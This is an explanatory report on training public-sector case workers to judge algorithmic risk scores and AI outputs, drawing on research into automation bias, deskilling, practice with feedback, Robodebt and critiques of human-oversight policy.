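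*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, an older review, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Vicente and Matute's warnings reduced the bias, which is consistent with the review if "prevented" means removed altogether. Trainers should keep warnings short and state them as numbers, then move on to cases.

### Letting trainees see the system fail

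Experiencing a failure can change behaviour more than hearing that failures happen. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced the aid missing a fault, while others only heard that it might fail. Those who had experienced misses later monitored the alarms more carefully and overlooked fewer faults, but they followed wrong diagnoses as readily as the others.

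The experiment was small, and running a plant is not much like talking to families, but the narrow effect is still a useful warning. Trainees who have seen a transcription tool omit the word "not" may be no better at noticing that a risk score includes a stranger's history. A course should therefore cover every kind of failure that the agency's own systems produce. Trainees should make a decision using the faulty output before the trainer reveals what was wrong.

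Seeing an aid fail can make people rely on it less, sometimes too little. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether they had already seen it fail once, and found that failures had particularly strong effects. Vicente and Matute cite earlier studies in which people who saw an AI fail at the start relied on it less afterwards, and note that a bad first impression can also make people too reluctant to use AI.

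The trainer should pair each example of a software error with a sound prediction that looked wrong. For example, a family with clean clothes, a tidy home and a friendly manner may have a high risk score of 19 because the software correctly found three earlier child removals under the mother's previous surname. Trainees who dismiss the score and then see the records learn that a prediction that conflicts with their own observations may be based on evidence they haven't seen.

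### Telling ordinary cases from unusual ones

A model tends to be more reliable for people who resemble those in its training data. If it was trained on households with up to six children, its prediction for a household with eleven is partly a guess. Staff should adjust that prediction more than one for a household with six or fewer, but people seem to find this hard.

*Warnings and Endorsements*, by DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, reports three online experiments in which participants adjusted an AI's predictions. The tasks included both ordinary cases, which resembled the AI's training data, and outliers, which did not. Participants' adjustments were too similar across the two kinds of case. As a result, their answers were 143 to 176 percent further from the best possible prediction than those of people who saw only ordinary cases or only outliers.

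The researchers then added alerts to tell participants when a case had values outside the usual range (a warning) or typical values (an endorsement).

| Alert | Reduction in distance from the best prediction |
|---|---|
| Warning on unusual cases | 35% |
| Endorsement on ordinary cases | 28% |
| Both | 49% |

If the two alerts had worked independently, together they would have cut the distance by about 53 percent (0.65 × 0.72 ≈ 0.47). The actual reduction was close to that, so people seem to have learned something from the endorsement that they did not learn from the warning. The measure penalises both needless and missing adjustments, which makes it more informative than a count of wrong predictions caught. In a third experiment, the alerts still helped with cases only slightly outside the usual range.

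A course that covers only when to doubt a model therefore misses part of the benefit. Trainers should ask the developers which kinds of case were common and which were rare in the training data, and teach both lists. They should also mix the two kinds in practice, since participants had trouble mainly when they had to switch between them. However, the experiments used numerical predictions, and an alert of this kind would not have helped with the boy's burn. His records may look ordinary, and the software never receives the important fact.

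### Practice on simulated cases

*Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to what an agency would do. Researchers usually measure appropriate reliance by comparing each decision with a right answer, and the paper starts from the problem that child maltreatment screening often has no such answer.

The researchers propose a standard they call critical use, which concerns how a person reaches a decision: they must judge the prediction against knowledge that only they have. A screener who writes "the score is 3, but it doesn't account for the burn the teacher saw this morning" meets this standard, whatever happens to the child in the next two years. Rejecting the score with "I never trust a 3" doesn't meet it, even if investigating turns out to be right.

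In the randomised online experiment, novices practised screening reports with an AI's predictions, at an accelerated pace and with no real family at risk. They could read a written narrative of each case, which the AI model could not use. The researchers compared the novices' pattern of disagreement with the AI to that of experienced workers, and analysed how the novices explained their decisions.

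After practice, the novices disagreed with the AI in much the same pattern as experienced workers. Their explanations drew on the narratives, which they had used to learn when to rely on a prediction. This suggests that part of what staff take years to learn at work can be practised in a much shorter time. But it doesn't show that the novices made better decisions, and a habit picked up in a quiet online exercise may not last in a busy office.

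In their 2022 paper, Kawakami and colleagues sketched two exercises that an agency could build. In one, staff decide past cases with the system's prediction and get immediate feedback. In the other, staff guess the score before they see it, then find out how close they were. The second exercise would have quickly corrected the Douglas County staff who thought parents' criminal records raised the score. Both exercises were design ideas, so an agency that uses them should check whether they work.

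### Whether to copy experienced workers

A course can reasonably aim to make trainees more like experienced workers if experienced workers' disagreements with the system are mostly justified, as they seem to have been in Grimon and Mills's trial. Experienced workers also know the law, the local services and how an investigation affects a family.

Experienced workers may be harder to mislead. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, correct AI feedback raised students' accuracy by 13.0 points, about as much as for participants overall. Incorrect feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 points, twice the loss for participants overall.

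However, experience gives only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the inexperienced ones.

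Other evidence is also mixed. The Swedish case workers whose overrides beat the algorithm were no more experienced than their colleagues. In a 2025 study by Wilkins and Benett, summarised in the National Children's Advocacy Center's bibliography, 581 social workers and ChatGPT answered predictive questions about 12 anonymised referrals. ChatGPT was more accurate than the average social worker on 11 of them, but the difference was not statistically significant. Experienced staff may also share local prejudices, which novices who copy them will learn.

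The model's prediction target is also a poor standard for judging case workers, because the agency already has software that predicts it. Kawakami and colleagues warned in 2022 that measuring staff by how well they predict that outcome assumes they should learn to act like the system.

It seems best to base model answers on experienced workers' reasons rather than their decisions. The trainer could give each practice case to three of these workers separately and ask each for a decision and the facts behind it. A fact goes into the model answer if someone could check it, it is relevant to the legal question, and the score doesn't already reflect it. If the three still disagree after comparing their facts, the case is probably a judgement call. Trainees can discuss it, but the trainer shouldn't mark them right or wrong.

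### What feedback adds to practice

Practice without feedback can make people worse. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 94 novice counsellors to practise with or without feedback in a 75-minute online session. Both groups chatted with simulated patients, which the researchers had built from a language model with help from experienced counsellors. The feedback group also got written comments on its replies from another language model.

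The table shows changes in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. Fewer suggestions count as an improvement because novices tend to offer solutions before listening.

| Skill | Practice alone | Practice with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reflecting what the patient said, and asking questions | No significant improvement | Improved by 0.32 to 0.39 |
| Empathy | Worsened by 0.52 | Improved by 0.23 (not significant) |
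| Holding back suggestions | Improved by 0.39 | Improved by 0.28 (not significant) |

The researchers offer a plausible explanation for the pattern, which is that trainees learned whatever the simulation rewarded. The simulated patients reacted sceptically to suggestions, so both groups learned to make fewer. But the patients responded the same way whether or not a counsellor showed empathy, and trainees who got no feedback gradually stopped trying to show it. Language models rated the transcripts, so the study can't show whether a real client would have noticed the difference.

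If a practice case ends as soon as the trainee clicks "override", overriding has no consequences, while following a wrong score leads to a lecture. Trainees will soon learn that overriding is safer. The exercise should show how each error affects a family, including the visit to a frightened mother who had done nothing wrong.

Feedback should come after the trainee has committed to a decision. Louie and colleagues cite earlier research in which live suggestions distracted learners and made them dependent, so that they sometimes did worse once the help had gone. Their system's feedback identifies what the counsellor did well and what to improve, explains the goal at that point and offers an alternative reply. A trainer can use the same structure. A trainee who screened out the girl with a score of 20 might get this note:

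> You were right that the score can't reflect the mother's treatment, which ended in March. But you relied on the grandmother's move without asking whether she had lived there before. Reassuring evidence needs to be checked just as carefully as worrying evidence. You could have asked the colleague who worked with this family two years ago.

When trainers use real past cases, it is better to base the feedback on the trainee's reasoning and tell her what happened to 100 children with the same score than to give the outcome of the case as the answer. Treating the outcome as the answer teaches the wrong lesson about probabilities. About 65 in 100 children with a score of 20 stay at home, so a trainee who sees the outcomes of five such cases has a 76 percent chance of seeing most of the children stay. She could easily conclude that the score overstates the risk, although it is exactly as accurate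 as the agency said.

Research on other tasks also supports combining feedback with teaching. *Feedback and education improve human detection of image manipulation on social media* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which feedback and educational content helped people detect manipulated images. Before adopting such a method, an agency should check that people also got better at recognising genuine images, because someone who labels every image as manipulated will detect all the manipulated ones.

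### How a course can teach blanket suspicion

A seeded case is a practice or test case in which the trainer has deliberately made the prediction wrong. Trainers need seeded cases because real faults are rare. If one prediction in ten is wrong, a trainee who works through eight ordinary cases has a 43 percent chance of seeing no wrong predictions. But a course full of seeded cases can make staff suspicious of every prediction, and the course may still appear to have worked because suspicious staff would do well on its exercises.

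In the table's invented example, staff overrode 30 percent of wrong predictions and 5 percent of right ones before the course. Afterwards, they overrode 60 percent of wrong predictions but also 20 percent of right ones.

| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 20 practice cases, 10 with wrong predictions | 7.5 | 6 |
| Errors in 1,000 real cases, 100 with wrong predictions | 115 | 220 |

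Errors fall in the classroom and almost double at work, because right predictions are far more common there. Using the letters from the earlier formula for override rates, let $q$ be the share of predictions that are wrong, $\Delta h$ the rise in the share of wrong predictions that staff override, and $\Delta f$ the rise in the share of right ones. The course reduces the number of errors only if

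$$q\,\Delta h > (1-q)\,\Delta f$$

When one prediction in ten is wrong, each additional percentage point of right predictions that staff override cancels out a nine-point gain in overriding wrong ones. In the example, staff overrode 30 percentage points more of the wrong predictions, so the increase for right predictions needed to stay below about 3.3 points, but it was 15. An agency that considers wrongly accepting a prediction worse than wrongly overriding one, or the reverse, should weight the two errors accordingly.

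Trainers can also create suspicion without seeded cases. They may open with a scandal, tell stories about colleagues who rightly rejected a prediction but none about colleagues who should have followed one, or praise every query that finds a fault and ignore those that end in "follow". Trainees who ask "What's wrong with this one?" before they have read the file have probably learned to expect a fault every time.

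### Writing the practice cases

The mix of cases prevents this better than any reminder to keep an open mind. The set below has 24 cases for a child protection agency. A score is "faulty" if the model would have produced a different one with correct records, which a trainer can establish. A "sound" score is correct as a prediction, but the right decision may still go against it.

| Kind of case | Number | What the trainee should do |
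|---|---|---|
| Faulty score, far too low, with evidence of danger | 2 | Report the fault and investigate |
| Faulty score, far too high, with reassuring evidence | 2 | Report the fault and screen out |
| Faulty score that agrees with a misleading first impression | 2 | Find the fault although nothing seems to conflict |
| Sound score, with weak or already counted evidence against it | 6 | Follow |
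| Sound score, with strong new evidence or a legal rule against it | 3 | Override |
| Sound score, with nothing against it | 9 | Follow without a query |

Of the six cases in which the score is sound and the evidence against it is weak, three should have high scores and three low. Otherwise trainees may learn that caution always means investigating. In one high-score case, the mother makes a good impression but has relapsed twice. In one low-score case, the home is untidy and the father is rude, but nobody can name anything that would hurt the child.

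The cases should also cover all three kinds of evidence: what people say, their circumstances and their behaviour. Eight cases could depend mainly on each kind. Within each kind, some evidence should be strong and some weak or mistaken, so that trainees can't learn a shortcut. If every child who discloses abuse has a faulty low score, trainees will learn to distrust low scores whenever a child speaks, and will misjudge cases where an interpreter has mistranslated the child's words. If behaviour never matters in the practice cases, trainees will stop recording it.

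Trainees need to see evidence about behaviour in a short recording by actors, because if they read that "the boy stepped behind his teacher", they don't have to notice it themselves. They also need audio of spoken evidence, because they can discover that a transcript has left out a "not" only by listening to the recording.

The faults should come from the agency's own system. Good sources are staff reports of suspected faults, scores that changed when an analyst recalculated them, and hand-corrected transcripts. The trainer must change names and other details to protect the families, then rerun the model on a test copy. Changing a child's age from 3 to 13, for example, might change the score, and keeping the old score would then create a fault that the trainer doesn't know about. The trainer should leave out cases that were in the news, because trainees probably know how they ended.

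Other services can use the same set with different faults. For an asylum office, a faulty summary might attach an applicant's hesitation to the wrong question. A benefits office should include a fluent answer with a real citation that doesn't settle the claim, since wrong answers with citations misled some physicians in a study by Chanda and colleagues. The set also needs correct answers with good citations, so trainees don't learn to distrust all citations.

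### A sample course

This course takes 12 hours, in six two-hour sessions. That is four times as much training as Douglas County gave its screening staff before the launch, but less than the physicians in Pakistan received. The first five sessions run weekly, and the last takes place a month later. Each practice case gets seven minutes for the decision and five for feedback, so eight cases take 96 minutes, which leaves time for an introduction and a break. Trainees can get through a query this quickly because the trainer has prepared cards with the answers to their phone calls.

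| Session | Cases | What trainees do | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What the system uses and predicts | 10 quick guesses | List the inputs and the prediction target, then guess scores before seeing them | Evidence for showing people the inputs, mostly from other tasks. Judgement for the guessing |
| 2. Their own evidence | 6 short exercises | Turn impressions into observations, judge their strength, cross out what the score already uses | Judgement, based on research into common mistakes |
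| 3. Failures and surprises | 8 demonstrations | Decide before learning which four predictions were faulty and which four were sound but looked wrong | Some evidence for experiencing failures. Judgement for the even split |
| 4. Practice alone | 8 practice cases, 4 with faulty scores | Work through each case and get feedback straight after deciding | Evidence for practice in child maltreatment screening and for feedback in counselling. Judgement for the number of cases |
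| 5. Practice in teams | 8 practice cases, 1 with a faulty score | Write down a leaning separately, then discuss and decide | Judgement |
| 6. One month later | 8 practice cases, 1 with a faulty score | Repeat the practice and discuss queries from their own work | Judgement |

Sessions 4 to 6 use the 24 practice cases described above. Before session 4, the trainer should tell the group that half of that session's scores are faulty, far more than they will meet at work. For sessions 5 and 6, the trainer should tell them only that faults are about as common as in the agency's own records. One score in eight is faulty in these two sessions, and the trainer should adjust that proportion to the local figure.

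No trial has tested this course as a whole. The evidence in the last column comes mostly from online participants, physicians and counsellors, so an agency should try the course on one team and revise it before training everyone. Before the tryout, the team should also work through some *Sibyl*-style cases together while the agency watches where people get confused. This may show that a session is unnecessary.

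The course mainly requires staff time. Thirty people would spend a total of 360 hours in class, and writing 24 good cases could easily take another 70 or 80 hours. If an agency can spare only three hours for training, it should spend the first on what the system uses and predicts and the other two on eight practice cases with feedback. Two of those cases should have faulty scores, one too high and one too low. At least three should have sound scores that trainees will be tempted to reject.

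## Keeping case workers' skills and authority in use

A case worker can lose the skills she learned in training if she relies on the score for most decisions, because she gets little practice in making them herself. She may also keep those skills but stop querying scores if a manager criticises her after every override. An agency has to deal with both problems, because a refresher course won't help a case worker who is afraid to query a score.

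### What happens when the AI is switched off

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas and other growths that could become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. The software switched itself on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. Before it was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

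*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections: the patients in the two periods differed, nobody reported how long the doctors spent looking, and other measures of detection did not fall significantly. The researchers partly answered the first by adjusting for patients' age and sex, which still left a clear fall in detection. The third is weaker than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas per examination fell by about a fifth, the same proportion as the main measure, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. However, the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

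A newer trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI software. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
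| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise from 31.9 to 39.5 percent was statistically significant. The apparent gain that remained afterwards almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. But the less experienced doctors' last phase came about 17 months after their first, and some did few examinations in it. They would probably have improved over that time anyway, which could hide a loss caused by the software.

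Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. People may look less carefully while they are used to having help, then recover once it is gone. Most case workers are in the Polish doctors' position, since they have a score for most cases and occasionally have to work without one.

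The Polish study also suggests that the most obvious remedy, having staff decide some cases unaided, may not be enough to preserve their skills. After the software arrived, the doctors did 47 percent of the examinations in the analysis without it, and their unaided detection rate still fell.

Experiments on other tasks mostly found some loss. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people answered reading comprehension questions. After the AI was removed, those who had used it skipped more of the remaining problems and solved 76 percent of them, compared with 89 percent for those who had never had it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people doing logic puzzles asked for more help when help cost less, and that those who asked for help did worse without it later. Weaker solvers may have asked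 more often, which could explain some of that difference.

Giving people feedback on how they use the AI may prevent some of the loss of skill. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who got such feedback later performed about as well without AI as people who had never had it. These experiments were all short, so they can't show what happens to a case worker over five years. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the medical review from October 2026, concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such losses are.

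An agency could find out more by introducing its tool in stages. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define what they call the skilling effect. In simplified form, it is

$$\lambda_t = \bar{Y}_t(\text{help until now, none today}) - \bar{Y}_t(\text{never any help})$$

Here $\bar{Y}_t$ is the average outcome of decisions made at time $t$. If higher outcomes are better, a negative $\lambda_t$ means that people are worse at working alone than they would be if they had never used the tool. Neither colonoscopy study had a group of doctors who never used the software, so both had to compare doctors' performance with their own earlier performance. An agency that gives a tool to some teams months before others would have a comparison group until the other teams received it.

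### Whether AI teaches novices or merely carries them

AI could do some of the teaching for new staff, who have less skill to lose but more to learn. In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) report two experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital with 576 medical trainees who were new to reading scans. All the trainees heard an hour's lecture on lung disease and then watched a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. In the first experiment, 336 trainees then judged whether each of 30 lung scans showed cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each trainee to see AI predictions during the workshop, while judging the 30 scans, at both stages or at neither.

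| When trainees had AI | Scans judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% |
| Workshop only | 71.0% |
| The 30 scans only | 75.5% |
| Both | 81.3% |

Trainees who had seen the AI only in the workshop did better when they worked alone, so they learned something from it. But their gain was 3.2 percentage points, less than half of what trainees gained from having the AI available while they judged the scans.

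The second experiment, with 240 trainees, found a larger effect. Those who had AI for the first 15 scans and then lost it judged 87.7 percent of the last 15 correctly, compared with 77.8 percent for those who never had it. While they had the AI, the first group disagreed with 76 percent of its wrong suggestions and only 14 percent of its right ones.

These results seem to contradict the experiments in which people got worse, but the tasks were different. He and colleagues point out that a trainee still had to look at the scan, with the AI's prediction next to it, and was competing for a prize. In earlier studies they summarise, the losses were concentrated among people who got complete solutions and could skip the thinking. By that reasoning, a summary that replaces reading the file threatens a new case worker's skills more than a score shown beside the file does.

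He and colleagues also simulated committees of three trainees who decided by majority vote. Voting raised accuracy by 7.1 points among trainees who had AI during the scans, but by only 2.3 points among those who had it just in the workshop, slightly less than the 2.7 points among trainees with no AI. Trainees who learn from the same AI may come to make similar mistakes, which would make a colleague's second opinion less useful. The effect was small, but child protection teams depend on second opinions.

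A novice in child protection can learn less from a score than from the AI in these experiments, which was right about 83 percent of the time and marked the suspicious spot on the scan. Douglas County's score doesn't use the allegation, so a new screener who studied hundreds of scores might learn which family histories often precede a removal, but she would learn nothing about how to talk to a frightened child.

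### When better software makes people less careful

Accurate software can also lead people to put in less effort. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview, judging only the applicants' mathematical ability. Some recruiters had an AI that was right about 85 percent of the time, and others had one that was right about 75 percent. Both groups knew how accurate their AI was.

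Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application and followed its advice more often. They also did worse on a measure that combined accuracy with confidence. But recruiters with the weaker AI spent more time than any other group, including those with no AI, so the weaker AI may have made people more careful, in addition to the better AI making them less careful.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, argues that people have drawn the wrong lesson from this experiment. By his calculation, recruiters made the right decision 74.4 percent of the time with the better AI, 75.4 percent with the weaker one and 72.3 percent with none. The two AI groups differed by only one point, and recruiters would have been right 85 percent of the time if they had simply followed the better AI. Collins concludes that people should not be doing simple prediction tasks like this.

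That may be right for sorting job applications, but a child protection screener who stops paying attention may miss a burn that the model has no record of. An agency should keep its staff alert by making them record evidence that the model doesn't have, since they can't get that from the score, rather than by buying a worse model.

Collins also notes that the instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" and the weaker one as performing "well". This wording may have caused part of the difference. An agency should be careful about how it describes a new tool to its staff.

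### Four ways to keep skills in use

The table estimates how many hours four practices would take each year in an office with 30 case workers and 2,000 reports. The figures are rough and meant for planning.

| Practice | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decide one report in ten before anyone opens the score | 50 hours, if it takes three people five extra minutes each | Weak, since unaided work did not protect the Polish doctors |
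| Write down a leaning before the score appears | 67 hours, at two minutes a report | Protects against some wrong advice, but may weaken good advice. Effect on skill unknown |
| Have a senior colleague sit in on two interviews per case worker | 120 hours of senior staff time, including feedback | Indirect, from the experiment with novice counsellors |
| Have new staff work through 20 closed cases before they use the tool | About 7 hours per new starter, plus the trainer's time | Mixed, since AI helped the lung scan trainees learn |

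None of the studies described here tested whether any of these practices preserves skill in a government office. Douglas County's teams decide before they see the score, but nobody has compared their skills with those of teams that see it first. An agency that adopts one of these practices should therefore treat it as a trial and check after a year whether it was worth the staff time.

If the score is useful, deciding some cases without it can also do harm. In Grimon and Mills's trial in Colorado, children seemed to be safer when teams could see the score, so hiding it permanently for one family in ten would be hard to justify. The team can instead record a full decision, then open the score and reconsider before anyone acts. That way the team practises deciding without the score, and the family still gets whatever protection it offers. For lower-stakes decisions, such as which jobseeker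 to invite to a workshop, an agency could reasonably leave the prediction out altogether.

Unaided decisions probably teach more when someone discusses them afterwards. The Polish doctors did plenty of unaided examinations, but the study does not mention any special feedback on them. A supervisor could pick five reports that a team decided before seeing the score and ask which facts mattered and which the team overlooked. She could also tell each case worker how they have used the score, such as "You followed 58 of your last 60 scores, and you wrote down something the score doesn't use in only nine of those cases."

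Supervised interviews matter because case workers get much of their private evidence from interviewing. Transcription tools can free the case worker to listen, but they can also tempt her to rely on the recording and listen less closely. The senior colleague should watch what the case worker asks after an unclear answer and whether she notices who else is in the room. Afterwards, both can write down what they observed before reading the generated summary, which may also help them find errors in it.

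The evidence is mixed on whether people should learn the work before the tool. The lung scan trainees learned more with AI than without it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, also found that doctors who had trained with AI performed better later, although they studied only six doctors and used old records. In favor of learning the work first, inexperienced people's performance tends to drop more when AI is wrong.

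A short delay before new staff use the tool is a reasonable compromise. They could decide 20 closed cases alone, see the tool's scores for those cases afterwards, and then start using it under supervision. Withholding the tool for a year would probably deny them useful lessons and might make their early decisions worse.

### Time, blame and permission to disagree

Case workers need time to use their skills. A benefits officer with a target of 15 decisions in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 30 minutes for each. A full query takes about half an hour, so each one leaves her time for one fewer decision. If the agency counts only finished decisions, it gives her an incentive to accept predictions. It could count a query as a decision, or lower the target by the number of queries it expects.

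Blame can have a similar effect. Suppose a case worker thinks there is a probability $p$ that a prediction is wrong. She expects blame $b_f$ if she follows a wrong prediction and blame $b_o$ if she overrides a right one. Overriding reduces the blame she can expect only if

$$p > \frac{b_o}{b_o + b_f}$$

If an agency blames a case worker equally for wrongly overriding a prediction and for wrongly following one, she is safer overriding once she thinks the prediction is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong override brings five times as much blame, she has to be at least 83 percent sure that the prediction is wrong. That may be part of why clerks in Poland's job centres almost never changed a profile that the algorithm had assigned.

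Case workers can also come under pressure to disregard low scores. After a child's death, an inquiry may ask why nobody looked beyond a low score, and staff may respond by investigating every family regardless of score. The agency should promise in writing to judge a decision by what the case worker knew at the time and whether she made reasonable checks. After a bad outcome, reviewers must ask the same questions whether she followed the system or overrode it. For example, they should criticize a case worker who ignored a clear injury, even if the score was as low as 3. If she carefully overrode a high score of 20, they shouldn't punish her just because the authorities later removed the child.

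Requiring a supervisor's approval can also discourage overrides. Allegheny County's staff still rejected some faulty scores when they needed approval, but a supervisor who takes three days to answer may prevent overrides in practice. Supervisors should answer the same day and write down their reasons if they refuse.

Managers should not set a target for the override rate. If the target is under 5 percent, staff have to follow wrong predictions once they have used up their overrides, and if it is at least 10 percent, they have to find something to reject. Managers who want a number could instead use the share of queries in which someone checked a relevant fact, because staff can raise it without changing any decision for the wrong reason.

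Staff also need a way to question the system as a whole. They should report suspected faults to someone outside the team who can have the model rerun and can suspend its use. That person should answer within a fixed time, perhaps five working days, and tell all staff each month which faults were reported and what has changed. If the same fault appears in several reports, the agency should search for other affected cases instead of waiting for staff to find them.

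### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when staff have no effective channel for objections. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used it to claim back welfare payments from people it believed had under-reported their income. The scheme spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight, which involved no prediction.

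Averaging annual income across fortnights went wrong for anyone whose income varied. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income was A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation would suggest that she had earned A$1,000 a fortnight while reporting no income, although all her reports were true. She would then have to prove that she did not owe the money, perhaps with payslips from several years earlier.

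In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. Some front-line staff had seen the problem early. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised her concerns with managers and, in early 2017, with the head of the department. The government kept relying on averaged income alone until November 2019.

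Taylor understood the fault and reported it without needing a course in questioning automated results, but the people who could have stopped the scheme did not act on her report. Better training for her colleagues might have spared some people a false debt, but it could not have made the method lawful. An agency planning a course should ask what would happen if a trainee found a fault of this size the following week, and who would have the power to halt the system.

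### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that rules about human oversight can make such failures more likely. Green examined 41 laws and official documents calling for human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. The policies assume that people can do this job, although most research suggests that they can't do it reliably. As a result, the policies give governments an excuse to use faulty algorithms, because having a human in the process makes the algorithm look safe. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the front-line worker who was supposed to catch it.

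A course like the one described here could serve the same purpose. An agency might answer every complaint about its risk score by pointing out that all its staff have passed the training, and the course would then help keep the score in use even if it is bad.

Green would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm until it had approval. This puts the burden of proof on the agency before launch, when it is still fairly easy to say no. Green does not propose banning algorithms or letting them decide alone.

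The best reply to Green is that oversight has sometimes helped. In the Colorado trial, children seem to have benefited when teams combined the score with their own evidence, and Allegheny County's staff followed faulty scores less often than sound ones. Given these results, the claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong as a general rule. Both groups had information that their model lacked, and the Colorado teams had time to talk.

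Neither case shows that people can make a bad system safe, because the Colorado tool was useful and most of the errors in Allegheny's scores were small. The results also fit Green's proposal quite well, since a randomised trial is the kind of evidence an agency would need for its justification. An agency whose staff decide alone, in ten minutes and from the same records as the model, can't use Colorado's result to defend its own arrangements.

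### When to fix or withdraw the system

Some problems that look like training needs are easier to solve in the software. Suppose a matching fault affects 100 families a year and staff notice it in 60 cases. A good course might raise that to 80, but 20 families a year would still have a wrong score, and staff would have to keep checking. Repairing the fault would correct the scores of all 100. Until the repair is ready, the software could display a warning on the affected cases.

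If a system makes serious errors that staff have no practical way to see, the agency should suspend it during the investigation. A benefits officer who can check a cited rule still can't check a score if nobody will tell her what goes into it. The agency should also suspend a system that makes serious errors if staff lack the time or permission to depart from its output. Calling them overseers would then be misleading, however well trained they were.

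An agency should withdraw an algorithm when its purpose or method is wrong. Green says that governments should not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, is badly suited to the decision or is untrustworthy, even with a person overseeing it. Robodebt's averaging failed on all three grounds. An agency should also withdraw a system if staff decide no better with it than without it, even after the agency has repaired known faults and given them time to use it properly, because the system then wastes money and attention.

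If the system alone does better than staff using it, Collins would take staff out of the decision. That may be right for sorting routine paperwork. But for a decision about someone's home or income, the law may require real human involvement, and the person affected may have circumstances that no record contains. The agency could limit staff to checking for those circumstances and let the system handle the rest of the prediction.

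Whoever owns the system needs the authority to switch it off, and the office has to be able to keep working without it. A team that has screened every report with a score for three years may resist losing the tool, even if its scores are bad. The agency could switch the tool off for one planned day every few months, with extra staff on duty, and check urgent cases against the scores that evening. It would learn which decisions take longer without the tool, what information staff can no longer find for themselves, and which staff have forgotten how to look for it.

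## Testing trainees on cases with known answers

After 30 case workers have spent 360 hours in class, their agency will want to know whether they have become better at telling wrong predictions from right ones. A test is a better way to find out than everyday casework, because the trainer knows in advance which predictions in the test are wrong, while nobody knows this at the time in everyday casework.

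*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways for an organisation to show that its staff can oversee an AI system. It could fill in a checklist, with items such as whether staff have had adequate training, or observe whether staff catch wrong outputs. The checklist is cheap, but an agency could tick every box even if its staff accepted every output. Observation costs more, needs someone who knows how to run a study, and may need repeating when the system or the staff change.

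### Building the test

The best test cases are closed ones in which someone later established the facts. For example, a reviewer may have found that a family's score included a stranger's record, or a tribunal may have ruled that an AI-generated answer cited the wrong benefits rule. Such cases are scarce, so the trainer will have to add seeded cases.

As in the practice cases, a score counts as wrong only if correct records would have produced a clearly different score, regardless of what later happened to the child. A summary counts as wrong if it contradicts the recording.

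*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people rely on AI advice. It notes that researchers have mostly studied the usual measures of reliance on tasks with one fixed answer. Cases on which experienced staff disagree therefore don't belong in the scored part of the test. Cases where a legal rule or strong new evidence overrides a sound score don't belong there either, because a trainee who rightly stopped instead of following the score would lose marks. The trainer can put both kinds of case in a separate part and mark the trainees' reasons.

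Test cases should be new to the trainees and hard enough that few people get them all right. Trainees also shouldn't be able to recognise the seeded cases by their style. To check this, the trainer can ask a colleague who hasn't seen the answers to pick out the seeded cases from the wording alone.

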